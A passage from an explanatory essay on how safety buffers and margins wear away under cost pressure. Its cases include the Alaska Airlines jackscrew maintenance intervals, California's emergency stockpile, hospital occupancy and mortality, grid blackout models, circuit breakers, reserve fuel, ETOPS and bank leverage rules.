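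Each interval could look safe on its own. Engineers expected the threads to lose about 0.001 inch per 1,000 flight hours. At the aircraft's last measurement, in September 1997, mechanics first found 0.040 inches of play, exactly the permitted limit, and then 0.033 when they measured again. The threads would begin to give way at about 0.093 inches. At the expected rate, even a nut at the limit would have lasted another 53,000 hours, so measuring it every 9,550 hours seemed more than enough. But that rate depended on good lubrication. The safety of the long greasing interval depended on mechanics not missing a greasing, or on the next measurement catching the wear if they did. As with Rasmussen's three managers, each protection relied on another that was getting weaker.

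Dekker reports that the recovered jackscrew showed no evidence that it had been adequately greased at the previous interval, and that it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. Under the 1987 schedule, one missed greasing would have left a gap of 1,000 hours. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* adds that dry residue blocked the passage that should have carried grease to the threads. The aircraft flew nearly 9,000 hours after its last wear measurement. Under the manufacturer's limit, mechanics would have measured the wear again 1,800 to 2,000 hours before the crash. The NTSB concluded that both interval extensions were direct causes of the excessive wear.

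Mechanics measured wear across the whole fleet, which could have produced good evidence about the margin. But nobody required them to keep the readings, and Dekker notes that the manufacturer had shown no interest in them. In Dekker's explanation, an airline can immediately measure the time and money a longer interval saves, but cannot easily measure how much safety it has given up. After each uneventful interval, the new schedule became normal, and the next small extension started from there.

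The FAA was supposed to provide an outside check. The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reported that investigators found the FAA's oversight of the airline had been deficient for at least several years. After the accident, the FAA ordered greasing every 650 hours and a measurement every 2,000. The NTSB feared that even 2,000 hours was too long, because grit in the grease had made a jackscrew on a Hawaiian Airlines aircraft wear fifteen times faster than expected. At that rate, a nut at the permitted limit would reach 0.093 inches in about 3,500 hours, so a single missed measurement could be fatal.

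### California's medical reserve

A jackscrew wears a little on every flight, so regular measurements can show its safety margin shrinking. The owners of an emergency stockpile have much less to measure because it may go unused for years.

In 2006, fear of bird flu led California's governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, to propose $400 million of preparations. The plan included 101 million respirator masks and 7,183 ventilators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Flu Preparedness Would Make State a Leader*. The state bought less, at a total cost of $166.5 million according to ABC7 News. Its purchases included 50 million N95 masks, 2,400 portable ventilators and kits for 21,000 extra hospital beds, according to a newspaper investigation quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Failure to Prepare is Endemic* (2020).

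The state also spent $18.3 million on three 200-bed mobile hospitals. By 2011 it had not needed them, and a new governor, Jerry Brown, faced a $26 billion deficit. California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals* reports that he cut the $1.7 million for fresh supplies and for workers to set up the hospitals. The cut equaled about 9% of the purchase price and roughly one dollar in every 15,000 of the deficit.

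The quiet years alone can't justify this decision. For the planner in the earlier example, five quiet years lower the estimated yearly chance of a disaster only from 5% to 4%. The state's finances had changed far more than the danger. The lack of any recent disaster probably made the reserve easier to cut than a service people were using, because nobody would notice right away that the reserve was gone.

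Some people objected. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (2011) pointed out that three-quarters of the state's hospitals stood in earthquake zones and that nearly 600 hospital buildings were at real risk of collapse. Howard Backer, who ran the state's emergency medical services, compared the reserve to an insurance policy. In March 2013 he told a state senate hearing that there was no plan to maintain the mobile hospitals in the next fiscal year, according to the Idyllwild Town Crier (2013).

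When COVID-19 arrived, California released 21 million of its original 50 million N95 masks, some of them expired, according to KFF Health News' *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu, Officials Keep Close Eye*. Most of the other equipment had gone to local hospitals and agencies that received no money to maintain it, and much of it had expired.

Some parts of the reserve would have been more valuable in a pandemic than others. California had about 73,000 acute-care beds in 2011, so the 600 beds in the mobile hospitals would have added less than 1%, while the kits for 21,000 beds would have added almost 30%. The masks were cheap. At the price in the original plan, 50 million masks cost about $25 million, and if masks last five years, replacing a fifth of them each year would cost about $5 million. A governor short of money could reasonably have given up the mobile hospitals, at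 least as protection against a pandemic, and kept the masks.

California now requires hospitals to hold a three-month supply of masks and other protective equipment. This may work better than a central store, because hospitals use masks every day and can use the oldest first, replacing them before they expire. Hospitals also pay to hold the stock, so it no longer depends on each year's state budget. It still depends on the rule, which hospitals may come to resent after enough quiet years.

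### Finding out whether a buffer is necessary

Some buffers are unnecessary, and an organisation that kept all of them would have less money for the ones that matter. *Rasmussen and practical drift* cites the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's argument that variation in how people work usually leads to "a drift to success", as they learn to handle uncertainty. Starbuck and Milliken's claim that fine-tuning continues until a serious failure is too strong as a general rule, since researchers mostly learn about fine-tuning from accidents. Alaska Airlines' 1996 extension covered a whole package of tasks, and the NTSB blamed the crash on only one of them.

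Pooling the records of similar sites is faster than waiting for one site to build up a long record. Fifteen plants observed for twenty years provide the 300 quiet years needed to rule out a yearly chance above 1%. This works for dangers that strike each plant separately, such as a pump failure. A pandemic would probably hit neighbouring states together, so twenty years without one in fifteen such states count as only about twenty quiet years.

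Near misses are more common than accidents, so their absence is more informative. Suppose the chance of an accident is 1% a year and the chance of a near miss is 10% a year. The chance of going twenty years without an accident is then 82%, but the chance of going twenty years without a near miss is only 12%. A long record without near misses is therefore much stronger evidence that the danger is smaller than feared than a long record without accidents, if people reliably notice and report near misses.

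Dekker doubts that incident reports warn of accidents in very safe industries, because staff don't report what has become normal. Alaska Airlines' mechanics sometimes greased the jackscrew outdoors at night, on a lift in the rain, through openings barely large enough for a hand. Nobody treated this as an incident. Nobody treated a check that came thousands of flight hours later than the 1985 schedule required as an incident either, because the schedule itself had changed. Fixed measurements are harder to normalise. If the airline had recorded every reading of thread wear, a nut wearing at several times the expected rate would have stood out.

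For a stockpile, the useful measurement is how much each disruption consumes. Suppose a firm believes that its disruptions last twenty days on average, but in ten disruptions it has never used more than six days of stock. If its belief were right, each disruption would have about a 26% chance of ending within six days, and the chance of all ten doing so would be about 1 in 700,000. The firm can safely conclude that disruptions of this kind are shorter than it thought and reduce its stock, but it has learned nothing about other kinds of disruption, such as a war.

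Drills can provide evidence about a buffer before a disturbance occurs. A factory can lock away half its stock for a month, releasing it if production stops, to learn whether the line needs that half. A state that unpacks its emergency beds once a year learns how long they take to set up and which supplies have expired. But some buffers, such as a town's flood wall, are too important to remove as an experiment.

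For those buffers, engineers can use a stress test, which calculates what would happen under severe conditions. The result depends heavily on the conditions they choose, so someone who wants to remove a buffer can usually find a scenario mild enough to support the decision. At the expected rate of wear, a jackscrew nut would lose about 0.01 inches of thread in the 9,550 hours between measurements, and Alaska's schedule passes easily. At the rate later found on the Hawaiian aircraft, it would lose about 0.14 inches, more than enough to destroy even a new nut.

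The NTSB therefore asked airlines to do more than calculate normal wear. Before extending the interval for any task affecting a critical part, an airline would have to give the FAA technical data showing that the change created no hazard, and the interval would have to allow for missed or badly done work. Such a rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to cut the margin. It would still permit reductions based on measurements, which some industries have made safely, but not reductions based only on a lack of failures so far.

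## How added capacity is used up: hospitals and power lines

A rule like the NTSB's applies when someone proposes to cut a margin. If a hospital opens ten new beds and fills them within a year, nobody has proposed a cut, and the hospital can point to the patients it has treated. But when a bus crash fills its emergency department, it may have no more free beds than it did before the new ones opened.

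Larry Hirschhorn, who studies organisations, called this tendency the law of stretched systems. *Going Solid* quotes a version in which "every system always operates at its capacity", because people stretch any improvement as soon as they get it. The safety researcher David Woods also teaches the law, and adds in *Video 7 The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems* that the adaptations that keep a system working can leave it brittle if nobody manages them.

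The more plausible version of the law is that capacity added for safety tends to become output, because whoever controls idle capacity usually gains by using it. The literal version is false, since PJM's grid had more spare capacity than its target for years.

### Better brakes

Rasmussen's drivers use up the benefit of better brakes by what psychologists call risk compensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. Suppose a driver on a wet road at 72 km/h needs 40 metres to stop once she brakes. Brakes that slow the car 20% harder shorten this to about 33 metres. If she now drives at 79 km/h, she needs 40 metres again and has used the whole improvement to travel faster. If she fails to brake at all, she will hit an obstacle with 20% more energy than at 72 km/h. At 76 km/h, she keeps a little under half of the improvement in stopping distance.

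The strongest claim, known as risk homeostasis theory, is that drivers always return to the level of risk they accept, so better brakes can't reduce accidents in the long run. Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, tested this in German traffic with anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. The brakes had done well in tests, but few cars had them yet. According to the car website AutoSpies, results from taxi drivers in Munich and from a later study in Oslo showed that drivers took more risks with anti-lock brakes, and that collision rates did not differ significantly with or without them.

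That result could mean full compensation, or a modest benefit that the studies were too small to detect. If each group of taxis would normally have 200 accidents and the brakes prevented a tenth of them, the groups would differ by 20 accidents, and chance alone often produces a gap that large. The Oslo study, *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), describes earlier research as showing that changes in behaviour partly or completely offset safety measures.

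The US road safety agency, NHTSA, found no sign that drivers took more risks when they had anti-lock brakes. It lent drivers six cars with recording instruments, giving each driver anti-lock brakes for one month and ordinary brakes for another. The type of brake made no significant difference to any measure of driving. NHTSA also measured the speed of passing cars at roadsides in Ohio, and those with anti-lock brakes went no faster, even on wet roads. A safety device can also prevent fewer accidents than expected for reasons other than riskier driving. A British survey by the transport research organisation TRL found more accidents among older men and women who drove cars with anti-lock brakes. TRL suggested that younger men might be physically better able to use the brakes.

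Taxi drivers are paid for trips and know their cars well, which may explain why they compensated for anti-lock brakes when ordinary drivers did not. People can use up a margin only if they notice it, and they have more reason to use it up if they gain something by it. Most drivers rarely brake hard enough to notice anti-lock brakes, but a hospital manager sees empty beds every day.

### A grid that uses up its own margin

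Power lines have a margin too, the difference between the power they carry and the most they can carry safely. Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2004), in *Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems*, built a simulation of how this margin changes over decades. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, explain its workings, and *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics* (2020) gives a version with daily steps:

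1. Demand rises everywhere by about 0.005%, which adds up to 2% a year.
2. Each line has a small chance of failing at random.
3. A program finds the cheapest way to supply customers over the remaining lines, and cuts customers off only if it has to.
4. Each overloaded line fails with a fixed probability. If any do, other lines must carry their power, and the program returns to step 3.
5. If more than one part in 100,000 of demand goes unserved, the day counts as a blackout. The failed and overloaded lines return to service the next day with slightly more capacity.
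6. Power plants expand when spare generating capacity falls below a threshold.

If the simulated grid starts with plenty of capacity, it has few blackouts and therefore few upgrades, and demand gradually fills the lines. If it starts with overloaded lines, frequent blackouts lead to many upgrades and the load on each line falls. In an example from Dobson and colleagues, the average load settles at about 70% of what the lines can carry.

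Suppose demand grows 2% a year and each upgrade adds 5% to a line's capacity. The average line then needs an upgrade about every two and a half years to keep pace. In the model, only blackouts lead to upgrades, so blackouts must happen often enough to produce these upgrades. If every line's capacity suddenly rose by 20%, blackouts would become rarer, but demand growth would use up the gain in about nine years.

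Dobson and colleagues argue that the grid settles near a critical loading, above which one failure can easily bring down most of the network. They illustrate this with a simpler model of 1,000 components, in which every failure adds a little load to all the others. Let λ be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. In their example the initial disturbance also causes λ failures on average, so the expected total is

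λ + λ² + λ³ + … = λ / (1 − λ)

as long as λ is below 1. The table applies this approximation to their numbers.

| Average load, as a share of the limit | λ | Chance of no failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50 | 61% | 1 |
| 70% | 0.67 | 51% | 2 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 45% | 4 |
| 78% | 0.91 | 40% | 10 |

At an average load of 80%, λ reaches 1 and the formula breaks down. At 90%, a disturbance has an 80% chance of making all 1,000 components fail. As load rises from 60% to 78%, the average damage grows tenfold, but the chance that a disturbance causes no failures falls only from 61% to 40%. An operator who counts only the disturbances without failures would therefore see much less of the change than one who measures how far failures spread.

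### Blackout records and the doubts about them

Near the critical loading, the sizes of simulated blackouts roughly follow a power law. Dobson and colleagues found the same pattern in the blackouts that NERC recorded in North America between 1984 and 1998. The exponent was about −1.6 for one simulated network and between −1.3 and −2.0 for the North American records, depending on how they measured size. With an exponent of −1.6, blackouts above a given size are only about four times as common as blackouts above ten times that size. If damage is proportional to size, large blackouts therefore do more total harm than small ones. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) reports that researchers also checked the model against historical statistics from the western North American grid.

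The match doesn't prove that real grids use up their margins this way, because other processes can produce similar statistics. *Improving power-grid systems via topological changes* (2023) mentions a proposal that blackout sizes follow a power law because city sizes do. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) finds too little statistical evidence that real power networks organise themselves toward a critical point, and calls the model of identical components highly stylised. Dobson and colleagues say it is an open question how close real grids are to the balance in their simulation.

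The simulation also assumes that demand for electricity grows steadily. Without that growth, as on PJM's grid before the rush of data centres, the simulated lines would keep whatever margin they had.

The simulation also shows how a safety improvement can backfire. Dobson and colleagues changed the rules so that lines did not fail when fewer than ten were overloaded, as if operators had become better at handling small problems. Small outages became rarer, but once the grid had settled into its new balance, large ones were more common than before. The small outages had been prompting upgrades. With fewer of them, demand kept growing on lines that nobody had strengthened, so more lines were close to their limits when a disturbance was too large for the operators to handle. Dobson and colleagues compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up and fuel a huge one.

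In the simulation, engineers learn which lines are weak only from blackouts. Real engineers also respond to near misses and simulated failures, though less intensely. If they strengthened a line whenever its measured load passed a set level, they could prevent small blackouts without losing this information, so the simulation is not an argument for allowing them.

### A hospital with no free bed

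*Going Solid*, by Richard Cook and Jens Rasmussen, describes an American hospital that had no spare beds left. Near the end of a routine operation, a nurse called the recovery room and learned that it was full. One patient there needed an intensive care bed, but that bed held a patient who was ready for an ordinary ward. The ward bed held a man who was waiting for a relative to drive him home, so the operating room had to wait until the relative arrived.

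Cook and Rasmussen took the name "going solid" from nuclear power slang for a boiler that has filled with water. A boiler is manageable while it contains some steam, but suddenly becomes harder to control when the steam is gone. Hospital units are normally loosely coupled, because when intensive care is full, new patients can wait in the recovery room for a while. Once every unit is full, a discharge from one affects all the others. The hospital in the example stayed full for about five weeks, and senior managers began deciding on individual beds and the start times of operations.

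Staff also responded to the shortage in ways that prolonged it. Some claimed that a free bed was still being cleaned, or kept a recovered patient in intensive care to hold the bed for someone coming out of planned surgery. Both tricks preserved slack for one unit by taking it from the rest of the hospital.

Running full can pay well for a hospital, because it spreads the cost of buildings and staff over more patients. In Rasmussen's model, this cost gradient pushes the hospital toward filling every bed. Cook and Rasmussen add a "marginal boundary", the limit that an organisation treats as acceptable in practice. After a painful and well-publicised accident, this boundary moves sharply back toward safety. In long periods without one, staff sometimes cross the boundary without consequence, and it gradually moves outward. At one hospital, surgeons had begun operating before an intensive care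 bed was free, expecting one to open up. Once, a patient in intensive care got worse and could not leave, so the surgeons had to cancel an operation after the next patient was already under anaesthetic.

The paper offers cases and a model but no measurements, and Cook and Rasmussen acknowledge that little research existed on the subject. They also expected some of the safety gained from better information technology to be lost, because hospitals might respond by working closer to the limit.

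### Deaths on crowded wards

Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013), in *Stress on the Ward*, looked for the point at which crowding starts to kill patients. They used the records of 82,280 patients with one of six dangerous conditions, such as a stroke, a heart attack or pneumonia, in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals in 2004 and 2005. For each of a patient's first seven full days in hospital, the researchers took the highest midnight occupancy the patient had experienced so far and estimated how it affected the chance of dying that day. They fitted a line with one bend and estimated the bend's position from the data.

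Deaths rose steeply above 92.5% occupancy (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 96.0%). Below that level, occupancy had no detectable effect on deaths. About 17% of patients experienced crowding above the threshold, and Kuntz and colleagues attribute 78 of the 541 deaths among them, or one in seven, to it. Their explanation is that hospitals first use up other buffers, such as overtime, temporary staff and cancelled operations, and that when these run out, doctors and nurses cut corners and make more mistakes under stress.

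Doctors in a full hospital may send the healthiest patients home early, which would raise the death rate among those who remain even if crowding did no harm. To allow for this, Kuntz and colleagues kept discharged patients in the data as survivors, and a second method gave almost the same threshold. They also adjusted for age, other illnesses, month and department. But they had no reliable count of usable beds, so they treated the highest number of patients a department ever had as its capacity. The 92.5% threshold is a percentage of that number. They also had no daily staffing figures.

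Later research supports the claim that crowding is dangerous more clearly than the claim that the danger begins at a single threshold. *The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality* sets a separate threshold for each of 102 Swiss hospitals, at the utilization level the hospital exceeded on its busiest 15% of days. Niggli reports in *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality* that smaller hospitals reached their limit much earlier. *Survival among people hospitalized with COVID-19 in Switzerland* reports that survival began to worsen when national intensive care occupancy passed about 70%.

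Chance helps explain why small hospitals can't run as close to full without running short of beds. Suppose patients fall ill independently, and the number who need a bed averages 85% of the beds. A hospital with 100 beds has too few on about 5% of days. One with 25 beds has too few on about 18% of days, because a few extra patients are a much larger share of its capacity. The larger hospital runs short about that often, on 19% of days, only when average demand rises to 92% of its beds. At 95%, it runs short on 28% of days.

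### The price of a fixed limit

More beds protect patients only if some of the beds stay empty. Kuntz and colleagues calculated that 1% more capacity would have saved about 22 lives a year in their sample, at a cost of €30.4 million. The estimate assumes that the number of patients stays the same. If a hospital with 90 patients in 100 beds adds ten beds and admits nine more patients, its occupancy is 90% again, so the original 90 patients are hardly any safer, although the nine new ones benefit.

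A fixed limit on occupancy would prevent this, because the number of empty beds would have to grow with the hospital. *Hospital bed capacity and usage across secondary healthcare providers in England* gives two limits for safe and effective care, 85% from the Royal College of Emergency Medicine and 92% from the health service's national bodies. Such a limit works only if it counts just the beds that have staff. Otherwise, a 100-bed hospital could lower its occupancy from 90% to 82% by putting ten extra beds in a corridor without hiring a nurse.

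Suppose a hospital with 100 staffed beds is 95% full on average and patients stay five days. It admits 19 people a day. Limiting average occupancy to 85% would reduce this to 17, or about 730 fewer patients a year. Since the hospital can't turn emergencies away, it would have to make the whole reduction in planned treatment. If half of the admissions are planned, about one planned patient in five would have to wait or go elsewhere, and some would get worse while they waited. To treat everyone within the limit, the hospital would need 12 more beds.

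Some of that cost is avoidable. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that if hospitals kept the extra 1% of beds ready but staffed them only on crowded days, they would save the same number of lives and the cost would fall to €17.4 million a year. Sharing patients among hospitals less than 30 kilometres apart would have prevented about a third of the deaths from crowding without any new beds, though competing hospitals may refuse to cooperate and patients may not want to move.

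Dobson and colleagues propose a similar limit for power grids, based on how far failures spread. They expect it to be hard to maintain because the cost of carrying less power is certain, while catastrophic blackouts are rare. Hospital managers face the same difficulty when they postpone operations to keep a bed free, because they know which patients have to wait but will probably never know whose life the free bed saved.

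## Buffers that lasted and margins that were safely reduced

Cost and competition do not always remove slack. American stock exchanges have had circuit breakers since 1988. A circuit breaker stops all trading for a while after a steep fall, so that traders have time to find out what is happening before they sell more. It takes up nothing until prices collapse, so exchanges do not have to defend it every day, as a hospital manager has to justify keeping a bed free when patients need one. Airlines have also carried reserve fuel for decades, although it costs them money on every flight.

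### Circuit breakers

The SEC, the US securities regulator, approved the first circuit breakers after share prices crashed in October 1987. The table follows the history in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022). It shows falls in the Dow Jones index of large companies until 2012, and in the broader S&P 500 index after that.

| Year | One-day falls that stop trading | Length of the first halt |
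|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points (12% and 19%) | 1 hour |
| 1996 | 250 and 400 points (by then 4.5% and 7%) | 30 minutes |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points | 30 minutes |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | 30 minutes or 1 hour, depending on the time of day |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes |

Share prices rose so much after 1988 that a 250-point fall went from being 12% of the index to 4.5%. Because the circuit breaker's triggers were set in points, it became more sensitive without anyone deciding that it should. In October 1997 the market reached both triggers in one day, and the industry thought the falls were too small to justify stopping trading. Percentage triggers replaced the points, but they were too high to halt trading in the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when prices dropped 9% and rebounded, so the SEC lowered them.

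The new triggers stopped trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On 16 March the S&P 500 fell 7% within a second of the opening. Exchanges halted trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds on time, but about 5,000 options trades still went through, and the exchanges had to cancel them.

It is less clear whether the halts calmed traders. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by exchanges and trading firms, concluded that they did, and the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, also called circuit breakers effective. The SEC found the evidence inconclusive. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with. Prices also tend to swing most just after the opening and then settle, with or without a halt. The index fell further after each halt, reaching more than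 12% below its previous close on 16 March. But the SEC saw no sign that the halts had done harm, and it made the rules permanent in 2022.

The circuit breaker therefore survived without proof that it works, which is easier for a buffer that interrupts trading so little. In the ten years after 2012, the four halts removed one hour of trading out of about 16,000. Competition didn't threaten it either, because the rules halt all the exchanges together, so customers can't switch to one that is still open.

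The rules also require testing and review. Large trading firms must take part in a test every year, and NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) announced one for 11 April 2026. Exchanges must report to the SEC within six months of any halt and review the rules whenever the market falls by more than 5%. According to NBC Los Angeles' *How much do stocks have to drop before trading is halted?*, the S&P 500 fell nearly 6% on 4 April 2025. That was enough to require a review but not to trigger a halt. Other countries also use circuit breakers. *Wall Street is getting trampled by an AI sell-off* (Goldman and Towfighi, 2026) reported that South Korea's stopped trading for 20 minutes in June 2026 after the country's main share index fell 10%.

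Exchanges are now extending their hours, and some will trade 23 hours a day. Few people trade at night, so a single large order can move prices a long way. During the day, the exchanges already block trades in a share at prices too far from its recent price. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves similar limits for the night, generally 20% above or below recent prices. The exchanges proposed these limits themselves and expect to introduce them on 6 December 2026. The night limits are weaker because reaching one doesn't automatically stop trading in the share. Even so, the market's buffer is growing along with its capacity, which often doesn't happen in hospitals.

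### Reserve fuel

American rules require a domestic airline flight to take off with enough fuel to reach its destination, continue to the most distant alternate airport in its flight plan, and then fly for another 45 minutes. Most flights land with the 45-minute reserve unused. Carrying that reserve burns extra fuel because it makes the aircraft heavier.

Suppose this reserve weighs 1,800 kilograms, and carrying it for three hours burns fuel equal to 9% of its weight, or 162 kilograms. At a dollar a kilogram, an airline with 1,000 such flights a day spends about $59 million a year to carry fuel it hardly ever uses. With 150 passengers on each flight, that comes to slightly more than a dollar a ticket.

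If airlines could choose how much reserve fuel to carry, a cautious one would pay the $59 million while a less cautious rival saved it, and passengers couldn't see the difference. Because the law sets the same minimum for both, the reserve gives neither an advantage. The law doesn't protect the extra fuel that many captains load, for example when they expect bad weather, so an airline under cost pressure can still discourage it.

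Reserve fuel is also unusually hard to use up unnoticed. The crew can read the quantity on a gauge, and under international rules a pilot who expects to land with less than the final reserve must declare an emergency. The pilots are on board, so they share the danger if they misjudge the fuel.

Cost has influenced which aircraft the fuel rules cover. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), earlier rules didn't explicitly require airliners with three or four engines to carry the extra fuel they might need to reach a diversion airport. The FAA called gaps of this kind "a very real safety risk". It extended most of its requirements for long flights over remote areas to passenger aircraft with three or four engines, and expected the whole rule to cost $20.9 million over 16 years. But it exempted freighters with the same number of engines. Boeing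 explains, in an account available from AeroSavvy (2015), that freight operators considered the cost too high for the benefit and the FAA agreed. A freighter carries only a few people, so less is lost in an accident, and a buffer worth its cost on a passenger flight may not be worth it on a freighter. The exemption shows that a regulator can weigh costs as a firm does, though regulators are supposed to count everyone's losses.

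### Twin-engine aircraft over the ocean

For decades, American rules kept two-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time, at single-engine speed, of a suitable airport. The limit was a margin against the second engine failing after the first. It also made many ocean routes longer or impossible for these planes, which burned much less fuel than aircraft with three or four engines. The FAA acknowledges that airlines increasingly pressed it to relax the limit.

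In 1977 the FAA allowed some flights in the Caribbean to go as far as 75 minutes from an airport. It raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985, for airlines that wanted to fly to Europe, and to 180 minutes in 1988. From 2000 it allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific, but only when weather or airport conditions ruled out a 180-minute route. It called these flights ETOPS, or extended operations.

To qualify, an aircraft type needs a record of how often its engines shut down in flight. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* sets the maximum permitted rates shown in the table, averaged over twelve months and across all aircraft of that type worldwide. The last column gives the chance of losing both engines on an eight-hour flight, assuming that each engine fails independently at the maximum permitted rate and that the aircraft then needs the longest permitted diversion.

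| Time from an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 12.5 million flights |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 52 million flights |
| More than 180 minutes (here 240) | 0.01 | 1 in 156 million flights |

If λ is the number of shutdowns per engine-hour and T is the length of the diversion in hours, the chance of losing both engines is 16λ × λT. The first factor covers two engines running for eight hours each, and the second covers the remaining engine during the diversion. Because the rate is squared, halving it allows a diversion four times as long at the same risk. The limits on the shutdown rate were stricter than needed to keep the risk constant, so aircraft that met them could fly further from land while the calculated risk fell.

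The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the engines fail independently, as it was for the Texas power plants. Bad fuel can stop both engines, and so can a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. The 2007 rule therefore restricts maintenance on both engines during the same visit. To compensate for letting planes fly farther from an airport, the FAA also required other protections, including three independent electrical generators and enough fire suppression in the cargo hold to last through the longest diversion plus 15 minutes.

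The FAA could measure the rate of engine shutdowns much faster than the rate of crashes. An aircraft type normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service before approval, which thirty twins flying 4,000 hours a year accumulate in about a year. In that time, a fleet would average about five shutdowns at a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, and twelve or thirteen at 0.05. At the higher rate, it would have five or fewer only about 1.5% of the time, so a year of service is enough to distinguish the two rates. Alaska Airlines had no comparable number for its jackscrews when it lengthened the intervals between inspections.

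The FAA continues to monitor the shutdown rate after approval. If the rate rises above the target, the agency asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it, and it can order repairs or withdraw the approval. Airlines also normally needed at least a year of reliable operation at 120 minutes before they could get 180-minute approval, according to the Federal Register (2003).

The FAA describes the programme as highly successful. Twins made fewer than 1,000 such flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. Defense Daily calculates that at a rate of 0.01, an engine shuts down about once in 6,200 eight-hour flights. At 1,000 flights a day, that is about 59 shutdowns a year to learn from. If the engines failed independently, a double failure on a 180-minute route would occur about once in 570 years.

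These figures come from the agency that approved the flights, end in 2004, and count shutdowns rather than accidents. They still strongly support the claim that evidence can justify removing slack. The old limit had been necessary because engines were unreliable. Engines had since become measurably more reliable, and the airlines saved fuel.

Cost pressure later reduced the service evidence required for approval. For the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced a way to qualify before an aircraft had any service record, based on design work and demanding tests. A mixed method requires only 15,000 engine-hours in service. A fleet with a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours would have about a 74% chance of no shutdowns in that time, and one with a rate of 0.05 would have about a 47% chance. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of a low shutdown rate, and approval depends mainly on the tests.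 In the full test programme, the manufacturer must fly diversions of the maximum length on one engine, and trace and resolve the problems it finds. The threshold for 120-minute flights hasn't changed since, according to the text that CustomsMobile checked in September 2026.

### Bank capital

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its owners. A bank with $100 billion of loans and other assets and $5 billion of capital can lose $5 billion before its depositors or other lenders lose anything. Shareholders often prefer less capital because the same profit then gives them a higher return on each dollar they invest. If the bank fails, much of the loss falls on the deposit insurer and on people who never owned its shares.

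After the financial crisis of 2008, regulators made large banks hold more capital. Some requirements depend on risk, so a bank needs more capital for a business loan than for a government bond. The leverage ratio requires the same capital for both. The largest American banks also had to keep a buffer above the minimum leverage ratio.

In November 2025, three US agencies reduced that buffer, a change the OCC, one of the three, announced in *Modifications to the Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Standards* (2025). ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies approve revised supplementary leverage ratio standards for largest banks* (2025) explains that the rule replaced a 2% buffer with half of an existing surcharge that varies by bank, and capped the new buffer at 1% for large groups' subsidiary banks. The rule took effect on 1 April 2026.

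Travis Hill, then acting chairman of the FDIC, the deposit insurer, explained the change in *Final Rule to Modify the Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio* (2025). His main reason was that the leverage ratio should be a backstop, so that the risk-based rules would usually decide how much capital a bank needed. Suppose a bank must hold 5% capital against every asset, and its shareholders expect a 10% return on that capital. Buying $1 billion of government bonds requires $50 million of capital, which must earn $5 million a year. If the bonds would bring in only $2 million after other costs, the bank won't buy them. A riskier loan of the same size needs the same capital and may bring in $20 million. A leverage ratio that is too high can therefore push banks toward risk.

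Stephen Miran, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed in his *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025) and wanted to go further. He proposed leaving government bonds and deposits at the central bank out of the calculation altogether.

Two other governors voted against the rule, which the Federal Reserve passed 5–2. Michael Barr (2025), in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, objected that it cut the capital required of the groups' banks by $219 billion, weakened the backstop, and probably wouldn't make the market for government bonds more resilient. Lisa Cook (2025), in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, opposed the large reduction at banks with government-insured deposits. Both would have accepted a smaller change.

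American Banker's *Regulators finalize revised leverage rule for big banks* reports that required capital fell by less than 2% for big banking groups as a whole but by 28% for some of the banks within them. The groups must keep almost as much capital as before, but they can hold more of it outside the insured banks. The change therefore gives more reason to worry about the deposit insurer than about the groups as a whole.

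Hill's argument is sound if regulators judge risks correctly. The leverage ratio is useful when they don't, just as a pressure tank needs a margin in case engineers have misjudged its strength. Government bonds can also lose value before they are repaid. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after losses on bonds that carried almost no risk of default, and Miran's exemption would remove protection against such losses.

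The agencies had no measure like an engine shutdown rate to guide them. They can observe whether banks buy more government bonds under the new rule, but they can't learn from quiet years whether the remaining capital is enough. More easing may follow, as American Banker reported that analysts expected broader changes, including a new proposal on Basel III, the international capital standards.

### When more protection makes things worse

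All this assumes that a buffer helps when it is needed. Perrow doubted that, because safety devices make a system more complex. At Three Mile Island, one of them contributed to the accident. Sagan developed the objection in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, where he considers whether more guards would make nuclear plants safer. Don Norman summarises Sagan's reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) and adds one of his own.

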